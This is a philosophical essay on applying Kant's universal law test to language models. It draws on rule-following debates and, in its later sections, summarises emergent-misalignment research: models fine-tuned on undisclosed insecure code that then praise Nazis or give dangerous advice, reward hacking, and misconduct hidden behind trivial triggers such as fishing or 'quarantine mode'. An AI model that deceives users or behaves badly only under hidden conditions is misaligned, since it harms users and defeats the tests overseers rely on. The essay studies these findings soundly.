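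The rule requires a plan to state the agent's reasons as the "most general set of conditions" that he thinks justify what he does. The thief's plan therefore mentions an item rather than a watch, since any other item he wanted would have served as well. The rule also removes the heron from the borrower's plan, because he never took it to justify anything. This answers tailoring better than either logic does, but it depends on what the agent believes. Parfit's thief, who insists on a woman in white with strawberries and Spinoza, thinks those details are part of his justification, so they remain in his plan. Kim and colleagues also admit that a real thief's reasons would probably be more complicated. He might steal partly because the shop can bear the loss and no employee will get into trouble.

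Kim and colleagues apply the same principle to machines. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. If all ambulances did this on every trip, even without an emergency, other drivers would probably ignore the sirens and lights, so the plan fails. If the ambulance drives itself, they treat the designer of its software as the agent. They also think that any part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of explicit if–then rules.

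Anyone can at least read the conditions in such rules, which nobody can do with a thief's mind, but a person still wrote them. A good rule would restrict the siren to emergencies. A designer could instead tailor the rule to allow the siren only for ambulance number 41, and it would satisfy the formula just as well, because one ambulance sounding its siren without an emergency will not teach drivers to ignore sirens. Only the instruction to use the most general reasons excludes the tailored rule, and it depends on the designer being honest about what those reasons are.

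McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that the approach requires too much of machines. A system applying the principle would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand which conditions an agent takes to justify an act, and imagine a world where everyone has the same plan. He thought this was well beyond the AI of the time and perhaps any future AI. This part of the objection is weaker now that language models readily discuss people's reasons and imaginary worlds, although that does not make them reliable judges of either.

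Another of McDonald's objections has held up better. He imagines that everyone rides in self-driving cars and agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may veer into a group of pedestrians if they are fewer than its passengers. Kim and colleagues add two principles to their first, one requiring that an act maximize welfare and one requiring respect for other people's plans. McDonald argues that the veering policy satisfies all three but is still wrong, because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means of saving the passengers. He thinks a machine would need "ethical insight" to recognise this, or even what makes someone a person, and he doubts that a neural network could provide that insight along with the other facts.

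If he is right, one cannot first describe an act neutrally and then apply moral principles to it, because the description that matters most is already a moral one. For a similar reason, Timmons used the Formula of Humanity to select the relevant facts. But a programmer who adopts his solution must still find a way to represent treating someone merely as a means.

### How people universalize

Ordinary people ask "what if everybody did that?" without any formal logic. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied when people ask this, using threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

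They propose that people imagine everyone feeling free to do the act, not everyone actually doing it. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. What matters is therefore the number n of interested people, meaning those who would act if they felt free to. In their model, the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is:

1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

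U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody acts, and U(n) is the total if all the interested people act. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between them counts, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If τ is positive, the probability falls as U(n) drops below U(0).

In the main story, twenty people are on holiday by a lake when a more powerful fishing hook becomes available. If fewer than three use it, no harm results. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows, having asked, that nobody else will. In one version the others have no interest in it, while in the other all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions. Across this story and four similar ones, with 608 participants, 76 per cent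 found the act acceptable when nobody else was interested and 44 per cent when everyone was.

A follow-up with 250 participants tested whether people were just taking the neighbours' restraint as a sign of a social norm. In both versions the neighbours refused the hook out of a commitment to traditional fishing, but only one version had a threshold beyond which the fish would die out. In that version 51 per cent approved of John's act, compared with 93 per cent in the other.

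Levine and colleagues also tested something close to Korsgaard's practical contradiction. John now runs a motorised tour boat, and a new engine oil would raise his profits. If too many people on the lake use the oil, the fish die, which ruins the fishermen but does not affect his tours. In a separate group that rated the consequences, 90 per cent said John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. On the practical reading, he may therefore use it however many others want to. Yet approval of his using it fell from 71 per cent when interest in the oil was low to 42 per cent when it was high. The participants evidently cared about what would happen to everyone on the lake. This is evidence about how people think rather than what Kant meant, but it suggests that the practical reading is narrower than the question people ordinarily ask.

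Not everyone universalizes, even in these cases. When participants judged the fishing story with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always approved and 18 per cent always disapproved. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer.

The participants had little say in how to describe the act, because the story described it as using the new hook and told them how many people were interested and how many hooks the lake could stand. But John's conduct also fits the maxim "use the new hook if nobody else is going to", and everyone could feel free to follow that without emptying the lake. Levine and colleagues suggest that the 44 per cent who approved despite high interest were judging by actual outcomes or existing rules. Some of them may instead have been universalizing this narrower maxim, and the experiment can't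 distinguish the two explanations. It isn't obvious that they would have been wrong to do so, since what the neighbours will do is far more relevant than a dream about a heron, although free riders also appeal to it.

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed people clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and carry it back to buckets. In each clip, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. Across 39 maps, one group of 49 people judged whether this was morally acceptable, and another group of 50 judged how universalizable it was. Unlike in the fishing study, nobody told the participants what would happen if everyone did the same.

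The researchers worked that out by simulation. Each simulated character takes the shortest route to the water, treating the others as obstacles and planning again at every step. The model averages the results of five runs per map. Everyone can leave the queue without much trouble on a map with a long open shore, but they get in each other's way on a map with one narrow path.

Kwon and colleagues found that universalizability played an important role in people's judgements, alongside the actual effects on welfare and harm. On one map, a character jumps the queue by entering a narrow path to a well after two others have entered it. This raises overall welfare and equality and does only marginal harm, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the well, it would have gone badly for all of them.

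The clips came with no statement of what would count as doing "the same", so people who universalized had to decide for themselves. They could have chosen "leave the queue when it slows nobody down", which fits some of the clips and would do little harm on any map. The simulation uses a blunter description, "leave the queue and go straight for the water", and it successfully predicts their judgements, which suggests that many people had something similar in mind. The simulated characters cannot choose a more flattering description of what they do. They all run the same planning program, so running the simulation shows what happens when everyone does it.

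## Does a trained disposition fix the maxim? The arguments

The characters in the queueing simulation all run the same program, so nobody has to guess what the others would do. Instances of a language model are similarly alike because they share weights. No published work seems to argue in full that this settles the maxim behind a model's acts, but the argument is fairly easy to construct.

### What the weights settle

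Suppose a firm builds an accounting assistant on a language model. A user asks it for an invoice for a job his company never did, which he plans to send to a customer, and the model refuses. The input x is all the text the model has received, including any instructions from the firm that the user cannot see. For each x, the weights w give a probability P_w(y | x) to every possible reply y, and software picks a reply by chance in line with those probabilities. If R is the set of replies that count as refusals, the model refuses with probability

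r(x) = Σ P_w(y | x), added up over every y in R.

Apart from the element of chance, the weights and the input determine what the model does.

A person may also have a definite disposition in every situation, but other people can find out very little about it. For example, we can't test whether the man who cheated Edith Marlow would have told her the same lie if she had been poor. We can't return him to the original situation, and if we staged it again, he would remember the first time.

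With the model, a researcher can send the invoice request to 1,000 fresh instances with no shared memory, count the refusals, then change one thing and count again. If 970 instances refuse, and the number stays the same when the user adds that he dreamt of a heron last night, the dream plays no part in the refusals. If only ten refuse when he says that his company finished the job on Friday, then it matters a great deal that the company never did the job. O'Neill's appeal to the agent's own intention also excluded the heron, but it relied on a man being honest with himself about his reasons, which counting doesn't require. The researcher could even detect a counterpart of Parfit's thief, because if a model refused only people who dream of herons, adding the dream would change the count.

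The counts are also relevant to the universal part of the test. If one instance refuses a certain text 97 per cent of the time, so does every other instance that receives it, and the developer can observe what happens when many instances refuse.

There is therefore a fact about what the model would do with any request, and retraining changes only what it does later. This is much more than we have for a person, but it leaves open which part of this is supposed to be the maxim.

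### Five things that might be the maxim

When the model refuses to write the invoice, at least five things could count as its maxim:

- The full function, which assigns probabilities to every reply for every input the model could possibly receive.
- The function in use, which is the same thing restricted to the inputs people really send.
- The internal cause, meaning whatever goes on inside the model that produces the refusal. This might be a pattern of activity that appears when a text describes fraud.
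- The stated reason, which is what the model writes if the user asks why it refused.
- The training text, meaning the rule that the developer wrote down and trained the model to follow, such as "do not help anyone commit fraud".

A model's behavior can easily differ from both the rule it was trained on and the reasons it gives. A developer might write a rule against fraud and end up with a model that refuses to write anything false, including harmless things. If the model has also learned to cite fraud when it refuses, its stated reason matches the rule, but neither accurately describes what the model does.

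The weights also determine these candidates to very different degrees. They determine the full function completely. The function in use also depends on the customers, so it changes when the firm finds new ones, even if the weights stay the same. The training text doesn't depend on the weights at all, since a developer can write a rule and fail to train it in. The stated reason comes from the weights, but only as the reply to another input, "Why did you refuse?" A differently worded question might produce a different reason, so the stated reason has no special authority as an explanation of the refusal.

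### The most tailored maxim possible

The full function does not work as a maxim, though it seems the natural choice because the weights settle it completely. Its circumstances are whole texts, so each entry amounts to "on receiving exactly this text, refuse 97 per cent of the time". If a model distinguishes 100,000 words and parts of words, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs that are 1,000 of them long. People will never send most of these, and they will hardly ever send a long one twice. Every entry includes the user's typing errors, the customer's name and the heron. A single entry therefore passes the universal law test for the same bad reason as the tailored loan did.

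Taking all the entries together as one policy avoids the problem of rarity, because every instance acts on the whole function all the time. But the policy then covers an enormous range of acts, including refusing to forge an invoice, helping a child with fractions and declining to insult someone. It is mixed, like the maxim of Parfit's egoist, so a single verdict on it would not show whether refusing to forge the invoice is permissible.

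Someone who thinks the weights fix the maxim will say that the researcher should use her counts to find out which features make a difference, and put only those into the maxim, rather than test the raw function. I think this is the best use of the function, but it still requires judgement, because features often matter by degrees. Suppose the refusal rate is 97 per cent for a blunt request, 93 for a polite one and 85 for one in Portuguese. The researcher can't tell from the counts whether politeness belongs in the maxim. She will probably treat the effect of Portuguese as a defect in the model and rightly leave it out, but she is then relying on a view about moral relevance, as Timmons did, and as Hoesch and Sticker did.

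She also needs a list of features before she can change one. Replacing "a job we never did" with "a job we finished on Friday" makes the invoice honest, but it also removes the word "never", adds a day of the week and lengthens the sentence. More comparisons can separate these changes, but only if she has thought of each change.

The function in use is more manageable than the full function because it leaves out texts that nobody sends. But it also leaves out any tendency the model has to sabotage its developer in circumstances that haven't come up yet, which is a serious drawback when assessing disobedience.

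### Two rules and a fifth case

Suppose a developer trains a model on four requests, and a user later makes a fifth.

| Request | Is the document false? | Would it deceive its reader? | Response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice for a job the company never did, to send to a customer | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| An invoice for a finished job | No | No | Comply |
| A receipt with a false date, for the tax office | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
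| A clean copy of a genuine receipt | No | No | Comply |
| An invented invoice for a class where clerks learn to spot forgeries | Yes | No | None |

Two rules fit the four training cases equally well. The falsehood rule is to refuse whenever the document is false, and the deception rule is to refuse whenever the document would deceive its reader. On the clerks' invoice, only the falsehood rule requires a refusal.

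Training on these cases can't favour one rule over the other, but the trained model will respond to the clerks' request in some way, so the researcher can try it. Suppose the model refuses. It may be following the falsehood rule, or it may be following the deception rule badly, if every false document in its training deceived somebody and it treats the class as a pretext. The refusal is correct under the falsehood rule and a mistake under the deception rule, but what would make one of these the model's rule?

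This is a version of a problem that the American philosopher Saul Kripke found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with a sum. Someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, "quus":

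x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

On that function, the right answer is 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild. But every sum the man has ever done fits it, so some other fact about him would have to rule it out.

His disposition to answer 125 is an obvious candidate. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite while addition is not, that they include tendencies to make mistakes, and that they determine what he will answer, not what he should answer.

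The finitude objection seems fairly harmless here. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the weights give probabilities for every text within that limit. A rule that differed from the model's behaviour only on longer texts would never affect anyone.

Finitude matters much more to people who have seen only a sample of the behaviour, and in practice nobody has seen more than that. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that success on a finite set of new cases does not show that a model has learned the rule for further ones. Their models were nearly perfect at adding numbers up to the length used in training and collapsed beyond it, so anyone who had tested them only on short sums would have concluded that they could add. Six remedies from earlier research often moved the collapse to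 longer numbers but did not remove it. Barman and colleagues think a model that had acquired the rule should keep applying it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually. They acknowledge that success on longer numbers depends strongly on the format of the digits and the conditions of training, so other models might not collapse.

The objection from error is more serious. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her disposition fixes her rule, she is perfectly following a strange rule that leaves out carrying. Likewise, if the model's disposition is its maxim, nothing it does can break its rule, so its refusal to help the clerks cannot be a mistake. More generally, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an essay on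 errors in computation, defines miscomputing as violating a computational norm, so we need to know what a system is computing before we can say that it has gone wrong.

One attempt to repair the dispositional answer is Jared Warren's 2020 proposal that a person means addition if he is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, such as when he isn't drunk or exhausted. For a model, we might exclude garbled text and inputs designed to confuse it. This would let us treat an occasional refusal as a slip. But the clerks' request is normal, and if the model refuses it nearly every time, the refusal is part of the rule under Warren's proposal. The encyclopedia also objects that a man could mean some odd function and steadily give the wrong answers by its standard, and that it is doubtful any description of normal situations could exclude this without already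 saying what he means.

David Lewis thought that we mean addition rather than quaddition because addition is more natural, quaddition being "worse by a disjunction". His proposal would exclude a rule like "refuse forgeries unless the user dreamt of a heron". It helps less in choosing between the falsehood rule and the deception rule, since both are natural.

*Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* treats a disposition as a real cause, distinct from the behaviour it produces, and leaves it to science to identify. This favours taking the internal cause as the maxim. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that leads the model to refuse and appears both for the forgeries in training and for the clerks' invoice. The pattern could be an accurate detector of falsehood or a poor detector of deception. More experiments would show when it appears, but we would still have to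 decide what it ought to detect.

We could ask the developer. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, discusses a computer that answers 5 and argues that having to ask its programmer confirms that nothing in the machine settles the matter. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues against Kripke that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid his criticism without circularity. Even if Stabler is right, that would tell us which function the model computes, but a model that computes a function on which it refuses the clerks could still be trying and failing to follow the deception rule.

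Kripke's solution was that a community's practice of correcting its members makes some answers right and others wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this to argue that language models don't follow rules at all, because they produce output that fits our patterns without taking part in the practice. Barman and colleagues add that a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of people's judgements. That seems hasty for a model in development, since its developers correct it, sometimes for months. But the people who correct it have the training text, or something like it, in mind.

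So it matters whether that text governs the model or describes it. *Computational Intention*, a paper on the philosophy of computer science, distinguishes whether a specification and a program agree from which one governs the other, and holds that intention determines which one governs. If the developer's text against deception governs, the model is wrong to refuse the clerks. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) instead treats rules in general as models of consistencies in behaviour. On that view, the text is wrong about the model, and somebody should rewrite it. Both are reasonable ways to use a text, but the model can make mistakes only under the first, which judges it by a standard from outside the weights.

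### Copies and calculators

The case for the weights also assumed that all instances do the same thing. Functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, relies on a similar assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, advise an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would be best. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that when several systems implement the same function, they give identical results for logical reasons, even if none of them causally influences the others.

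The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains a little money. A very reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If she made her prediction by running the agent's own decision function, the theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the choice and the prediction are two outputs of that function. Taking both can seem sensible, since the money is already there or not. The theory resembles Kant's test in that an agent that decides for every copy of itself can't make an exception for itself. But under the theory the agent chooses the output with the best results, whereas Kant looks for a contradiction.

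MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objected that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill's example compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is ours, and that no further fact settles it.

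For instances of one model, this isn't much of a problem. They run on copies of the same weights and turn numbers into words in the same way, so any interpretation that fits one of them fits them all. The problem comes back when "everyone" includes anybody else. Models from other companies have different weights, and next year's version of this model will too. Whether they do "the same thing" as this one depends on whether we describe what this one does as refusing false documents, refusing to deceive or refusing unlawful requests.

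MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't run anyone's algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Similarly, two companies' models might refuse the same requests because they learned from similar text. Functional decision theory would presumably treat this match as a mere correlation. Kant's test should count both models if they act on the same maxim, however differently they work internally. Models therefore don't need to share a function to share a maxim.

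Another difficulty for functional decision theory does not arise for the universal law test. To compare outputs, an agent following the theory must consider what would happen if a fixed function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is logically impossible. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. The universal law test requires supposing that everyone did what this model already tends to do, which is possible.

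MacAskill also complains that it is unclear whether the theory evaluates acts, agents or decision procedures. The same question arises for a model. A rule can be good overall and still produce a bad act, so a disposition might pass the test even though refusing the clerks helped nobody.

### Whether a machine can have a maxim

These arguments may be irrelevant if a maxim must be a principle that someone adopts. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Kant's ethics applies only to beings with free will and a faculty of choice. They say a machine carries out commands that its programmers chose for the sake of the users' happiness, and cannot choose to do otherwise. They call its acts "amoral". At best these accord with duty, like those of Kant's merchant, who charges a child the same price as everyone else because it is good for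 business. In their view, programming the machine with the categorical imperative wouldn't help, because the imperative would become another instruction for reaching a goal someone else had set.

Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, reaches a similar conclusion from a passage in Kant about automata. Kant wrote that if the ultimate cause of a man's acts lay in God, the man would be a puppet, or one of Vaucanson's mechanical figures, "built and wound up" by the supreme craftsman. Applying this to AI, Fedotova argues that a system's unexpected behavior is an error, which a human being will correct, and not an expression of the system's will.

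Manna and Nath's description of programming doesn't fit language models very well, since nobody writes a model's weights as a list of commands. But the weights still come from a process that other people started and controlled, so Kant's remark about automata still applies. The comparison with the merchant is weaker. He has a maxim, something like "charge everyone the same price, in order to keep customers", and we can test it. His fair dealing lacks moral worth because he doesn't act from duty. So a machine whose acts merely accord with duty might still have a maxim. To show that it has none, Manna and Nath need their further claim that nothing in the machine chooses.

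Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts that claim but denies that it matters. A child whose parents forbid lying may tell the truth out of obedience, without understanding why lying is wrong. Her conduct still fits the principle, though she isn't yet a full moral agent. In the same way, Sanwoolu argues, we can use the universal law test to decide what a machine may do without regarding it as an agent in Kant's sense. We would be treating it as morally constrained but not morally accountable.

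This seems to me a good answer to whether anyone may apply the test to a machine, but it makes it harder to decide what to test. O'Neill could take the relevant description from the maxim a person acts on, because a person adopts a maxim. If nothing in the machine adopts one, her solution is unavailable, and someone else has to choose the description. In the example of the child, it comes from the parents' rule. For a model, it would come from the training text, but the model might not do what that text requires.

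Sanwoolu's own experiment shows that the test's result can depend on which maxim is assigned to an act. Sanwoolu told Gemini, Google's language model, that a man named Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini answered that Harry would use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, which failed the test. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini gave three. Using whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency, would probably fail. Using this oven because he cannot afford a better one might pass or fail, depending on the framing. Using it just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass.

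The question said nothing about Harry's finances or his plans. Gemini supplied both, and its verdict changed with them. Sanwoolu takes the mention of poverty as a sign that the model can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts, and perhaps it can. A better model than the 2024 Gemini might reason more carefully about Kant, but it could presumably also think of more maxims. If a model can supply details that change its verdict on Harry, we should be cautious about accepting the reason it states for its own refusal.

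### Which acts occur, and under which description

The weights determine which replies the model gives and how often, but not the description under which it gives them. Even the probability r(x) depends on which replies we count as refusals and include in R. For example, we have to decide whether the model has refused if it writes the invoice but marks it "specimen".

The gap is clearest with the goal. A maxim needs a goal, but the full function supplies only inputs and outputs. The model might refuse the false invoice to protect the customer or to keep its developer out of court. More reruns can help the researcher distinguish these goals. The researcher can request a document that would deceive nobody but would expose the developer to a lawsuit, and see whether the model still refuses. Similarly, we would learn a lot about Anscombe's man at the pump by finding out whether he would keep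 pumping after everyone had left the villa. But if two goals would lead to the same reply to every possible input, the researcher cannot distinguish them by rerunning the model.

One might object that a difference with no effect on behaviour can't matter, and for one part of the test that is right. If "everyone" means the instances of this model, a world in which they all have these weights contains the same refusals, thwarted fraudsters and disappointed clerks however we describe the rule. A person's intention is different, because each new description of the borrower's act gives us a new world to imagine.

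But Korsgaard's practical contradiction compares that world with a goal. Refusing every false document partly works against the goal of protecting people from fraud, because clerks who never see a practice forgery will miss some real ones. The same refusals may work very well if the goal is to keep the developer out of court. So the verdict can still change although every act stays the same. We have to get the goal from the internal cause, the stated reason or the training text, and these can differ. We need experiments to find out how closely a model's behaviour follows the text its developer trained it on.

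## Training experiments: which disposition does a model acquire?

A published experiment closely resembles the case of the clerks who wanted an invented invoice for their class. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on computer code with security holes. Some models learned from examples in which users asked for ordinary code and got flawed code without warning. Others learned from examples with identical replies, but in which the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Only the first group went on to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

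### Same code, different request

Betley and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that repeated the experiment, reports that Betley's insecure set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a vulnerable reply. A control set paired the same requests with secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken both.

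Betley and colleagues wrote eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", to test how far the bad behaviour spread. Later studies ask a model each question 100 times and have another model grade the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 65 per cent when the prompts evoked programming. It praised Nazis, stated falsehoods and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code, or on flawed code that users had requested, did not show it.

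Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because of what it implies about the assistant. Someone who gives a teacher flawed code need not have bad intentions, but someone who hides the flaws from a customer probably does. In terms of a maxim, the act A stays the same, but the circumstances C change, and a different goal G then explains the act.

However, the two requests differ in their circumstances as well as their descriptions, because the teacher gets what she asked for while the customer is deceived. The experiment therefore shows that a morally important difference in circumstances can affect what a model learns. To show that the description alone can do this, an experiment would have to keep the customer deceived and change only how the training text describes the deception.

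### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues came close to doing this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They started with training examples that teach an unwanted trait. To each example they added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to show that trait. They left the requests and replies unchanged, fine-tuned the model as usual, and removed the instruction before testing.

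In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the instruction preceded the Spanish half during training, the model reliably answered in French.

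For the insecure code examples, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The users in these examples still asked for ordinary code and got code with undisclosed security holes. When the instruction was removed after training, the model still wrote insecure code, but its misconduct elsewhere almost disappeared. The same instruction also worked for models trained on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training a model to express unpopular tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also make it broadly misaligned, and the instruction reduced that effect too.

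The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented the broad misconduct, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Small differences in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than those that mentioned only being "evil".

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by raising the probability that the model already gives to the bad replies. Suppose a model gives the next piece of a flawed program a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the instruction and 1 in 5 with it. The usual measure of training error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so the instruction lowers the error from 6.9 to 1.6. Training should then change the model's general tendencies less, because the instruction already accounts for much of the bad behaviour.

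Compared with the teaching experiment, this is better evidence that a description given in training shapes the resulting disposition. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in its own training, and that the company has started to use inoculation.

### Putting the reasons in the replies

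A description can also go into the replies themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of fictional situations in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competitor's work. The assistant in these transcripts did not take the unethical option. This training reduced the rate of misconduct in similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also tended to discuss its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

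Both sets of transcripts showed the right action, so the action alone evidently taught the model little. But the better transcripts came from different instructions and may have been better in other ways, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement from a much smaller set in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The improvement depended heavily on a final round of rewriting to make the advice fit Anthropic's principles, without which the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

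Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, says that training even quite narrow behaviour often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this would not help the person. A model trained on this rule might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

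The example is hypothetical, and Anthropic presents the general claim as its current understanding. But the insecure code experiments make it plausible that training a model on a narrow rule can have wide effects. If it does, a developer who applied Kant's test only to the rule about professional help would be testing a much narrower principle than the one the model had acquired.

### Conditions that ordinary tests miss

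Training can also leave a model with a disposition that depends on a trivial detail. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well on the usual questions. But when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time, although he had not asked for a recipe. It never did so when the user said he was bored on a road trip.

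They found similar hidden conditions after several treatments that seemed to cure emergent misalignment. In the table, the fishing figures are for one question, while the others are averages over the eight questions.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes with some poisoned fish dishes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
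| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested | Materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code that users requested | Materials for a class | Near 0% | 0.3% |

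Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code. The table suggests their tests could have missed some remaining misalignment, although very little remained after 10,000 good conversations.

GPT-4.1, trained on flawed code requested for a class, had apparently learned that providing such code was innocent. But when a question mentioned preparing class materials, its answers were sometimes misaligned. A model trained on secure code did not react this way, and GPT-4o barely did, even though it was trained on the same requested code as GPT-4.1. The same examples can therefore give two models different dispositions, so a model's disposition can't be inferred from the examples alone.

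Chance also affects which disposition a model acquires. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that taught it to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, whenever the user asked for a certain format. They inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and without a system prompt most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler in that format. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models called themselves Hitler 90 per cent of the time and others never did, though they had trained on the same data and differed only in the random element of training. Even the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

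Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training error by changing how it behaves in general, or only when certain features are present, such as a code template or the mention of a class. Ordinary tests reveal the general change but miss the conditional one unless they happen to include the right feature.

Fish plays the same role here as the heron in the loan from Edith Marlow. It has no bearing on whether the model should mislead anyone, but it affects whether the model does. Parfit's thief, whose maxim mentions strawberries and Spinoza, seemed too strange to exist, yet ordinary training accidentally produced something rather like him. Reruns would reveal the condition only to a researcher who already suspected that fish mattered, and with a real training set she might have no reason to suspect it.

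It is unclear how serious this problem is for commercial models. The experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on fixed examples, and some conditions reduced the problem. With the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time after training on another model's replies, but 11.6 per cent after training on its own filtered replies. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 per cent after ordinary training and 3.1 per cent when the examples included the written reasoning behind each reply.

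### A new word for bad behaviour

Inoculation prompts use ordinary words, which also appear in other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a word. They added it to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model and trained the model on documents about a quarantine mode that the word stands for. In the documents, AIs give harmful advice or deceive people while in this mode and behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that used the new word to put the model in quarantine mode.

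Without the word, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time in later tests, against 49 per cent for a control that had seen similar system prompts but none of the documents. On a wider range of tests, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Harmless features of the training examples, such as answering in German, still carried over.

However, the model did not limit its risky advice to prompts containing the invented word. The sentence "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21 to 51 per cent, and a sentence with "sandbox mode" raised it to 38. Neither sentence had this effect before training on risky advice. In related experiments with training by reward, telling the model that it was not in the special mode often still triggered the misconduct.

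The model learned a rough approximation of the condition in its training documents. The documents stated about as explicitly as a text can that the condition was the invented word, but the model also responded to familiar words with similar meanings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to take the maxim from the training text.

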